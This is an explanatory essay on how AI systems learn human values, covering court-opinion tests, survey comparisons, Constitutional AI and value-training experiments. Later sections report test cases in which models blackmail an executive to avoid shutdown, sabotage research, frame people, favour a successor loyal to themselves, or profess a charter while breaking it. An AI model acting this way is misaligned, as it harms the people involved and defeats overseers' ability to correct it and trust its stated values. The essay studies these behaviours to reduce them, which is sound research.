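Judges, unlike people answering opinion surveys, have the authority to settle whether someone broke a legal duty. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, proposed using their rulings to test and train AI systems. A *fiduciary* is someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests, such as a financial adviser or a trustee. Suppose a client tells an AI system to maximise her expected wealth at retirement. The system might follow the instruction by taking enormous risks, even though she wanted a comfortable retirement. Telling it to act as her fiduciary could rule this out without anyone listing every bad investment.

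Nay prefers such standards to exact rules partly because even simple rules can be hard to write down. In one experiment he cites, 52 programmers each wrote code to enforce speed limits, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same driving data.

Nay tested whether models understood the standard using American court opinions from 2018 to 2022. He started with more than 18,000 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. An OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 then split each opinion into steps, recording the circumstances, what someone did and how the court assessed it. Further filtering left just over 500 opinions. Models had to predict the court's assessment from the circumstances and the action. Text-davinci-003 got 78% right, the version before it 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27%.

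The score of 27% is lower than the 50% or so that always giving the same answer would have scored. But the models could also answer "unsure", which never counted as correct. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%.

The 78% figure has larger problems. The model that achieved it had also written the test, so it may have been good at recognising its own descriptions. Some of the descriptions also give the answer away. In one example, a bank "failed to monitor" a retirement plan's investments, and the court's negative assessment can be guessed from the word "failed" alone. Nay called the results provisional and planned to have paralegals check the data.

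The models in that test are also obsolete. More recently, Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments on how ordinary people judge negligence, consent and contracts, using language models in place of the original participants. Courts often have to decide what a reasonable person would do or understand, so predicting ordinary opinion can be directly useful to them.

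Court opinions are promising training text because they give reasons and explain how principles apply to unusual cases, and a system needs both to extend values to new situations. But a ruling settles what the law requires, and the law can be unjust. Virginia's courts, for example, once decided who counted as property, and a model could predict every one of those rulings without learning from them whether slavery was wrong.

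### Whether a benchmark can measure ethics

In 2025 LaCroix and Luccioni argued that nobody can build a benchmark to measure whether an AI system is ethical. A benchmark compares a system's answers with an answer key, and they argue that a key for ethics would have to contain moral facts. Philosophers disagree about whether any exist. If moral sentences only express feelings, as Ayer thought, or if all claims about objective values are false, there are no moral facts to put in the key.

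One of LaCroix and Luccioni's targets is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players chose, for example, between passengers and pedestrians, or between the young and the old. LaCroix and Luccioni object that the results describe what players preferred, which doesn't establish how a car ought to act. They add that philosophers design dilemmas like these to bring out conflicts between moral theories, rather than to produce agreed answers. They worry that a company could match its car to the players' answers and then advertise it as more ethical than a competitor's.

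LaCroix and Luccioni are right about the advertising. A company whose model predicts Americans' average ratings to within a point can honestly say so, but it can't conclude that the model is ethical. Their objection doesn't apply to the prediction, because they accept that there may be facts about social conventions, and the average rating of reading in church is such a fact.

They also consider the analogy that we can test whether a computer recognises pictures of unicorns, even though unicorns don't exist. They reply that this works only because the pictures exist. But people's moral judgements exist too, so by the same reasoning we can test whether a model predicts them.

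The argument's assumption that an answer key requires moral realism is less convincing. Constructivists also think that some moral claims are correct, because informed reflection would support them. Their key would be very hard to compile, but that doesn't make it impossible. A test can also be useful without a complete key. Under almost every moral theory, a driver should stop for a pedestrian, so a model that chooses to run her over has failed, whatever the truth about metaethics. Passing would show much less, since a model might stop for pedestrians and still treat people badly in many other ways.

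LaCroix and Luccioni also object that serious situations are often rare and no set of questions can cover them all, which would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the moral facts. A benchmark of 10,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 90% chance of missing any particular kind that arises once in 100,000. Tests of aircraft and medicines have the same problem, and engineers deal with it partly by deliberately looking for rare dangers instead of relying on random samples. For moral tests, that would mean writing more questions like the one about the missing friend's diary, on which people are most likely to disagree.

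## Survey comparisons: whose values the text carries

An average can hide wide disagreement. If half a country rates a behaviour 9 and the other half rates it 1, a model that estimates the average at 5 is right, but nobody holds that view. Opinion surveys count how many people chose each answer, so researchers can use them to test whether a model reproduces a group's disagreements and to find which groups it resembles most.

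### How researchers compare a model with a survey

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues turned 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans into prompts for nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options with the distribution of answers from everyone who took the poll, and from each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over.

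Their measure, the *Wasserstein distance*, is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone in a group trusts their neighbours "a great deal", on a four-point scale that runs down to "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is 1 step away, and one that always answers "not at all" is 3 steps away. Dividing each distance by 3, the largest possible, and subtracting the result from 1 gives similarity scores of 0.67 and 0.

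Suppose a group splits 60 to 40 against letting parents read a teenager's diary. The table compares three models that answer the same question many times.

| Model's answers | Gives the majority answer | Agrees with a randomly chosen member | Similarity to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 100% | 60% | 0.6 |
| "No" 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 1.0 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.9 |

The model that always says "no" matches the majority every time and agrees with more individuals than the other models do, but its answers give no sign of the 40% who disagree. Only the similarity score penalises this omission. However, a coin toss also gets a high similarity score, 0.9, without using any information about the group.

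### Who writes, and what they leave out

Pollsters try to survey a representative sample of a country, but nobody selects who writes on the internet. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, point out that English made up over 93% of GPT-3's training data. When OpenAI released that model, about 98% of people in Northern Europe used the internet, compared with 29% in Africa. Money, literacy, disability and secure housing also affect who contributes. Later training sets may include more languages, but people who rarely write will still be underrepresented.

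People who write about an issue aren't a random sample of the population. Suppose 9,500 of a town's 10,000 residents think it wrong to open other people's post, and 500 think it fine. If 1% of the majority write about it, and 40% of the minority do because they enjoy the argument, the town produces 95 texts against opening post and 200 in favour. A model trained on those texts would estimate support at 68%, when it is really 5%.

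People also leave out of their writing the values that everyone around them accepts. Johnson and colleagues compare such values to the water that a fish doesn't notice. Idioms sometimes reveal them. Americans say that the squeaky wheel gets the grease, while a Japanese proverb warns that the nail that sticks out gets hammered down. A model can learn a lot from proverbs, but it needs enough text from each culture to learn when people mean them.

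To study the effects of an unbalanced training set, Johnson and colleagues asked an early version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. They ran the tests between June and October 2021, before OpenAI had given the model much post-training. GPT-3 described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal as a case for immigration control. It turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist critique into dating advice that treated men and women as different by nature. GPT-3 replaced the author's values even though each prompt included the original text.

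The researchers interpreted the summaries themselves and describe the work as exploratory, so it doesn't establish how often this happened. Early base models were also poor at following instructions, so the dating advice may only show that the model had drifted off topic. The firearms case is harder to attribute to chance, because the summary shifted towards a familiar American position. GPT-3's summaries better preserved the values in documents from the United Nations and UNESCO. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language negotiated by many countries is less prone to this sort of change. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 had seen those documents, or similar ones, many times in English.

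### Old opinions in new models

Training text also comes from different decades, and opinions can change quickly. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Suppose a fifth of a training set's writing on this subject came from around 1958 and the rest from around 2021, and that the writers shared the public's views at the time. An estimate based on this text would put approval at about 76%, which matches neither poll.

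Two things should reduce this error. People have published far more online since 2000 than survives from the 1950s, so old opinions probably make up less than a fifth of the text. A model can also use context, such as a date or an old-fashioned phrase, to predict what people thought at a particular time. It is most likely to go wrong when the prompt contains no such clue.

Models can also become outdated, because they won't learn of changes in opinion after pretraining ends unless someone retrains them or supplies newer text. Surveys become outdated too. Many of the tests below use the latest wave of the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs and values, whose interviews took place between 2017 and 2022. If opinion in a country has changed since then, a model that reflects the change will score lower.

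*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) assembled 259 questions from that survey across several languages and historical periods. Its main findings concern geography. The models it tested matched opinion in a few countries reasonably well and in most countries poorly. A collection like this could also show which decade's opinions a model most resembles.

### Results across countries

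The studies from 2023 are now mostly of historical interest. Santurkar and colleagues found that the language models they tested differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Durmus study found models putting most of their probability on a few answers where people's answers were spread out.

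*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later evaluation of five GPT models, whose answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In the later versions, naming a country in the prompt brought the answers closer to that country's for 71–81% of countries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that this evaluation used only ten questions.

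Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested much newer models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They covered 13 country-language pairs, such as Jordan and Arabic, and asked each question in four ways. In one version, they simply asked it in the local language. In the others, they told the model that the user came from the country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict how a person from there would answer.

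The table shows how far each version of a question moved the model's answers towards the survey results (positive) or away from them (negative), compared with asking it in English without naming a country. The largest possible distance is 1.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
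| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three prompts that mentioned a country. Even the best improvements were modest. GPT-5.4's distance from the survey fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Gemini's figure is less reliable than it looks, because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction questions.

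The remaining distance overstates how poorly the models predict human answers. The number of responses in the study implies one answer per question in each setting, and Wedgwood and colleagues compared that single answer with the distribution of human answers. On a question that splits 60 to 40, even the best single answer is 0.4 away. Even a model that could predict every percentage in the survey would therefore show a large gap. Asking models to estimate the percentages would test this ability better.

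The results on language conflict with some earlier ones. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* found that changing the language could significantly steer models towards a particular country's opinions. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, changing the language changed the answers but mostly didn't make them more accurate. Part of the reason may be that they compared an answer in Spanish with the answers of everyone interviewed in Spanish, from Argentina to Mexico. It may also be unreasonable to expect more, because a model can infer very little about who is asking from the fact that a question is in Spanish.

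### Accuracy or stereotype

When a model answers as a Jordanian, it may draw on what Jordanians have written or on what other people say about them. Wedgwood and colleagues found the largest gains on religiosity, gender roles and attitudes to work, and the smallest on trust in institutions and on democracy. This is roughly what one would expect if the model relied on national stereotypes, because people write much more about whether a country is religious than about whether its citizens trust the courts.

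A stereotype can improve a model's score. If 80% of people in a country say religion is very important to them, a model that gives this answer for everyone there is right about those people and wrong about everyone else. Wedgwood and colleagues report that Durmus and colleagues' prompts about particular countries sometimes led to stereotyped justifications, which a comparison of multiple-choice answers would miss.

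Training a model on survey data can make this worse. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) trained six small open models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. It then had each model play the part of other respondents, using prompts that described their country, age, sex, class and education. Training brought every model's answers closer to those of the people it was playing, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

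But the models had also become much more uniform. Zhang and colleagues measured how much answers differed between people from different countries. The figure was 37.9 points for real respondents, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the training and below 11 after it. One version of Google's Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points of accuracy, but its score on this measure fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers whoever it was asked to answer as. When asked how often they attended religious services, real respondents used all seven options, and 39% chose the most common one. The trained models chose that option most of the time.

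These models aren't exaggerating the differences between nations, as a crude stereotype would. They treat everyone as a member of one worldwide majority. (Eriksson and colleagues' finding that models underestimate differences between societies points the same way.)

The scoring method helps explain how accuracy and uniformity can rise together. Zhang and colleagues compared each simulated answer with a person's answer so, as in the diary example, a model that always gives the majority answer matches more individuals than one that reproduces the split. On questions with a scale, they gave partial credit for near misses, which favours middle answers. Suppose 40% of people choose 1 on a five-point scale, 20% choose 3 and 40% choose 5. Answering 3 scores 0.6 on average and answering 1 scores 0.5, although twice as many people chose 1. The researchers did find models defaulting to middle options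 in this way. Larger models, or models trained on data from more than 280 people, might keep more of the variety.

### Inferring one person's values

A group's distribution of answers is a poor guide to any particular member's. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, tested whether a model could infer a person's values from their survey answers. They rewrote the World Values Survey as statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 real respondents, they showed each model up to 200 statements the person had chosen and asked it to pick that person's answers to 39 other questions. This is closer to extending someone's values to new questions than to predicting an average, although the new questions were still survey questions.

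The models picked the right answer between 55% and 65% of the time. The questions offered broad positions, such as agreeing or disagreeing.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 55% |
| GPT-4o, told only age, sex, country and similar facts | 60% |
| GPT-4o, shown 200 of the person's answers | 63% |
| Most common answer worldwide, for everyone | 65% |
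| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 74% |
| Small Llama model after training on other people's answers | 75% |

So a program that ignored the individual and gave everybody the most common answer did slightly better than GPT-4o after reading 200 of that person's opinions. The gap was larger with finer-grained answer options, at 49% to 36%. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, since the program knew the most common answers from the survey and GPT-4o had to guess them. But the last two rows show that someone's answers contain useful information about their other opinions, and GPT-4o mostly failed to use it.

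Some values were much easier to infer than others. GPT-4o got 79% of the questions on happiness and well-being right, but only 58% of those on economic values. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Facts like age and country did almost as well as 50 of the person's own statements, at 60.3% to 60.6%, but Jiang and colleagues warn against relying on them because this invites the stereotyping described above. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen tried replacing a person's ratings with a short written description of the values that might lie behind them. The descriptions kept over 70% of the useful information. Grouping people by these descriptions predicted their ratings far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups. This suggests that a short text can represent one person's values,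 provided somebody has first collected that person's judgements.

### One word, several values

Even people who choose the same answer may not mean the same thing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked in a survey how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

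Most respondents who wanted truthfulness asked only for facts or accuracy. Among those who explained, some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide, some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group wanted scientific or fact-checked claims. Others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular or politically incorrect. If most experts reject a claim that a vocal minority believes, one user would consider it truthful to leave the claim out, while another would consider that censorship. A system that had learned only that people value truthfulness would have no way to choose between them.

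Some requests conflicted. Of the people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Many people also attached conditions to their requests, such as avoiding abusive language "unless expressly requested", which a choice between two responses can't record.

The respondents were English-speaking crowdworkers who wrote about 40 words each, so the 49% is the share who thought of truthfulness at that moment, not the share who value it. None of the 1,500 respondents asked for democracy or forgiveness, though some of them surely care about these values. Two human coders also agreed only moderately on which values a response contained (kappa = 0.49).

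Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that models' continued factual errors suggest developers haven't identified what users want. That doesn't follow, because developers may know that users want accurate answers without yet knowing how to build a model that always gives them.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

When people disagree, it isn't obvious what a model that has learned their values should do. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three possibilities, which they call forms of *pluralism*. Suppose a mother asks whether she may read her daughter's diary, and the public splits 60 to 40 against it.

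- An *Overton pluralistic* model gives her all the reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable.
- A *steerable* model answers from whichever perspective she asks for, such as that of her church or of a psychologist who puts privacy first.
- A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it tells 60% of the parents who ask that they shouldn't read the diary and 40% that they may.

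The distributional form would be a strange way to give advice, because what a mother heard would depend on luck. It makes more sense for simulating a survey, and Santurkar and colleagues measured this form. But a distributional model reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Steerable models suit people with definite commitments, but someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and a broad label like "Jordanian" raises the problem of stereotypes again.

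Overton pluralism seems the best fit for the mother's question, but it depends heavily on what "reasonable" means. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if some inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population agree with it. By the second test, a defence of slavery would have counted as reasonable in 1700. They allow developers to add restrictions that would exclude such answers, but those restrictions come from the developers' own value judgements, not from the survey.

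### Missing from the text or suppressed by training

When a model misrepresents a group, there are two likely explanations. The group's members may have written too little of the training text, or post-training may have taught the model to give other people's answers. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps show which explanation applies. Developers can change how they train the model if post-training is the problem, but if the writing doesn't exist, they have to ask the group's members about their values.

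Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's base model ada was slightly more similar to conservatives (0.81) than to liberals (0.80). The post-trained text-davinci-003 was less similar to both groups, and closer to liberals (0.72) than to conservatives (0.68). It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Sorensen and colleagues later compared several models with survey answers from the United States and Japan, using a different measure, a distance on which 0 means the distributions are identical.

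| Model | US, base | US, post-trained | Japan, base | Japan, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Every post-trained model's answers were further from those of both countries. Sorensen and colleagues' explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for giving each answer as often as writers do, while post-training doesn't. The earlier calculation with diaries would suggest the same explanation.

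But these figures probably exaggerate how much the base models know. People's survey answers tend to be spread out, so a model that doesn't understand a question and gives each answer equal probability will look representative, as the coin toss did. Ada, the smallest of OpenAI's base models in the test, resembled political moderates more closely (0.82) than the much larger davinci did (0.79), which suggests that the score doesn't measure knowledge of Americans.

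Sorensen's dissertation has better evidence of suppression. He found that base models were also better at adjusting to different people's subjective judgements, which a model can't do by spreading its probability evenly. He then designed a post-training method that used more than 40 datasets of varied human answers and improved both instruction-following and several forms of pluralism. So post-training doesn't have to reduce variety. If GPT-5.4 gets closer to Jordanian opinion when someone asks for a prediction, as in Wedgwood and colleagues' results, it must have learned something about Jordanians that its ordinary answers don't reveal.

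There is also evidence that some values are missing from the text, or at least scarce. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine of their models, including the base models, poorly represented widowed people, Mormons and people aged 65 and over. Post-training can't fully explain that, or explain much of what Johnson and colleagues saw in GPT-3. But a base model can fail in this way even if the text contained the information. Alizadeh and colleagues showed that plain questions can fail to bring out moral judgements that a base model has learned.

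Before Jiang and colleagues trained their Llama model on survey answers, it did worst at inferring the values of South Americans. The training raised its accuracy for them by 18 percentage points, compared with 13 for people in Oceania. This doesn't show whether the survey answers taught the model something new about South Americans or brought out what it had already learned from their writing.

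## Training experiments: from describing values to acting on them

A model that predicts people's moral judgements could be useful even if it has adopted none of them, because engineers could build other systems that consult it. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made one part of alignment easier in this way. It usually gave sensible answers to ethical questions, and Barnett thought it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person. He concluded that specifying what people value was easier than researchers at MIRI had suggested.

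Barnett took some of his evidence from MIRI's own examples. In an essay by Yudkowsky, a genie asked to get your mother out of a burning building might throw her out instead of carrying her to safety. In a 2017 talk, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Both instructions leave out things the speaker obviously cares about. Barnett argued that GPT-4 would be unlikely to make either mistake because it generally does what people mean.

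Yudkowsky and Soares replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a very capable system to understand people, and had thought the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky's reason was that a mistaken goal, unlike a mistaken belief, need not lead to bad predictions. Barnett agreed that GPT-4's answers don't show that it cares. But he still held that MIRI had described two hard problems, stating the goal and getting a system to pursue it, and that GPT-4 was progress on the first.

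One of his critics pointed out that "ask GPT-4 what is good" is a short instruction, but so is "ring a random number and ask whoever answers", which nobody thinks would solve alignment. Another reader answered that a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the situation and can't advise on every decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system that makes them. This is a good reply, but someone still has to build the system so that it follows the advice.

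### Two meanings of "human values"

Part of the disagreement was over what "human values" means. A commenter noticed that Barnett used the term for what people say when asked what they value or would do, while the MIRI researchers meant something closer to what people would endorse after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and better reasoning. GPT-4 can provide much of what Barnett meant, but it would have to work out moral ideas that nobody has had yet to provide what the MIRI researchers meant. The commenter thought this was about as hard as making original discoveries in science.

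Soares illustrated the difference by imagining a model that was trained only on text written before 1990 and then asked what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the models then in development to propose anything like Yudkowsky's idea of aiming for what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster". He considered this only a loose test, because inventing the proposal is much easier than working out what people would want.

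Barnett answered that limited tasks don't need anything so ambitious. A system meant to cure cancer has to know that killing the patients doesn't count as a cure, and ordinary moral judgement is enough for that. He seems right about tasks that people can describe and check. But the history of slavery suggests that people's stated views may not be enough to guide a system that makes large decisions on its own.

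Some participants questioned whether predicting a preference is clearly different from having one. One asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicts what people want. Another, Vojta Kovarik, was willing to say that current models do care about our preferences. He thought the real question was whether they would still care when they also had other aims, when they met new situations, and when developers optimised them much harder. Researchers can test each of these, unlike "caring".

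### Stories and written principles

The idea of learning values from data is older than GPT-4. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2014, Hibbard (2015) argued that no set of rules can adequately describe human values, so machines should learn them statistically. He imagined a chief executive who tells a powerful AI system to maximise profits. A human manager would balance that order against norms such as "do not steal", but the system would respect those norms only if its instructions included them or if breaking them cost money. Hibbard also worried that a system built to satisfy people might change them to make them easier to satisfy. He proposed that it evaluate future outcomes from the perspective of humans at a different time, such as the present.

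In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed using stories to teach values to AI agents. People would write short accounts of how an everyday task usually goes, such as collecting a prescription. Software would combine them into a map of typical events and their order, and an agent in a simulation would earn reward for following the map. An agent rewarded only for getting the medicine quickly might steal it, but one trained on the stories would learn to wait in line and pay, without any writer having to state a rule against stealing.

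In 2019, Riedl, Harrison and two colleagues trained classifiers on *Goofus and Gallant*, an American children's comic in which Gallant behaves well and Goofus behaves badly, so each picture comes with a moral label. The classifiers could recognise some good and bad behaviour in other stories. They only label behaviour, but their labels could be used as a reward to train a system that acts.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers published *Constitutional AI*, a method that uses a general language model as the judge. The method starts with a list of written principles and a model that has learned to be helpful, even with harmful requests.

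1. The model answers a harmful request, such as how to read a flatmate's diary without getting caught.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles, then rewrites the answer. The researchers repeat this for many requests and train the model on the rewritten answers.
3. The retrained model writes two answers to each request, and a language model chooses the one that better fits a principle.
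4. These choices train a preference model, which scores answers. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People still wrote the principles and supplied the ratings for helpfulness, but they no longer had to judge which answers were harmless.

According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles and guardrails, while the new one puts more weight on judgement in particular situations. Anthropic also explains its reasons for what it asks of Claude, because it thinks this is more likely to produce good values.

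*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a recent version of the training. The researchers first trained a model on documents about a constitution's rules. They then gave another model the constitution, had it answer relevant questions, and kept the answers that fitted the rules. They trained the first model on these answers without the constitution, so it had to answer as if it could still read the document. Finally, the model went through reinforcement learning, with another language model checking each answer against the constitution.

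### Changing what a model reads about AI

Pretraining text contains a lot of writing about AI systems, from science fiction to safety research, and much of it describes them behaving badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such writing affects how a model behaves. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion word fragments. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, about 1% of the text was artificial documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

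The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of two-option questions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the assistant's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option. Some questions were drawn from articles and others from textbooks. The added documents described situations like those in the article questions, but the researchers wrote none for the textbook questions.

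| Pretraining text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The model therefore hadn't just memorised answers, although both sets of questions cover the same themes, such as deception and seeking power. The evidence that bad examples make a model worse is much weaker. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a model that scored 51% may just have had no consistent preference.

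The effect also survived some post-training. All four models went through the same further training on conversations and preferences. When the researchers also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well as including them throughout. (*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a study that added documents about compassion for animals after pretraining, suggests that a model may give more weight to what it learned last.)

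Richard Sutton's remark that a model's next piece of text is its own action helps explain these results. A base model that continues a story about an AI assistant predicts what the assistant would do. When the same model runs an assistant, its predictions become the assistant's actions. Learning a description of how AI systems behave can therefore change how a language model behaves, whereas reading about robots doesn't change a person's behavior in this way.

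Researchers at OpenAI gave the documents a harder test, using a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on the good examples, one on the bad examples and one on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On questions like those in the table, the versions still ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, the differences between their average scores weren't statistically significant.

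Surprisingly, stories about deceitful machines improved the model's conduct. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made alignment more prominent to the model, and that this mattered more than what the fictional machines chose to do. They trained on only one kind of document, so other kinds might work better.

### Giving reasons as well as examples

Anthropic had more success with documents and examples that explain why an action is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied scenarios in which earlier Claude models sometimes behaved very badly. In one, a model with access to a company's email reads emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

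The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that include ethical reasoning | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
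| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

In every example in the second and third rows, the assistant does the right thing. The examples that worked better also discuss why. Dataset size doesn't explain the difference, because the researchers found similar results after cutting every dataset to 8,000 examples.

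The advice results are more impressive because the training differs so much from the test. In the training conversations, the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the test the model itself has something to gain by behaving badly. Yet this training matched the best result from training on scenarios like the test, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and it led to better behaviour in a broader assessment of misconduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

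This fits the earlier point that preference data loses the rater's reasons. A model that learns only that an assistant declined to blackmail Kyle could generalize in many ways, including to a narrow rule about affairs. An explanation about privacy and coercion also applies to the diary in the shared computer. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the researchers had told the model that wrote the reflective examples to be honest, open and respectful of rules, which may have improved the answers in other ways.

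Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AI systems behaving admirably. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the texts weren't about blackmail. The starting rate is higher than in the table partly because it covers only the blackmail scenario. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which improved every version.

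Two other results suggest that the model attached its values to a character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the documents, models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. Language models learn to write dialogue for thousands of characters, which may be why their behavior can depend on a name in a way that a person's rarely would.

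All this evidence comes from a company studying its own product with its own tests. The researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that the tests miss, and they don't fully understand why the methods work.

### Reciting a charter and breaking it

In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, the later training agreed with the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two disagree. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter by assigning each voyage to a qualified crew, favouring those that have had the least work that year. Another set described clerks who always hire the cheapest crew.

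The researchers then trained both models on 8,192 examples in which the crew that fit the charter was also the cheapest. As with the two assistant programs that leave diaries closed, one out of respect for privacy and the other for fear of being found out, the training didn't indicate which motive was right. Any difference between the models therefore had to come from the documents they had read. When the researchers later made the two aims conflict, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

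But the effect was fragile. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the opposite aim, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell from 92% to 46%. The other 8,028 examples gave no indication of which aim to prefer, so the result is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests. Still, a small number of examples outweighed documents containing about 190 million word fragments.

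The model that now mostly broke the charter was hard to distinguish in conversation from the one that followed it. Both could explain the rules, and they said about equally often that they preferred following the rules to making a profit. Anyone who tested their values by asking about them would have been wrong about one of the models.

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The charter had seven clauses, but the examples covered only five of them, even when every example followed the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two clauses 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter, and 19% without that training. For a smaller Google model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

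Reading about the charter made much less difference when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of examples in post-training. Some models quoted the charter in their reasoning but still hired the cheapest crew.

The setting was artificial, and the researchers ran most versions only once. A charter about invented shipping crews also has no support in ordinary pretraining text, whereas thousands of books condemn blackmail. This may partly explain why Anthropic's documents worked better. The experiment is still good evidence that training can change a model's conduct with almost no change in its statements about values.

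### How misconduct spreads

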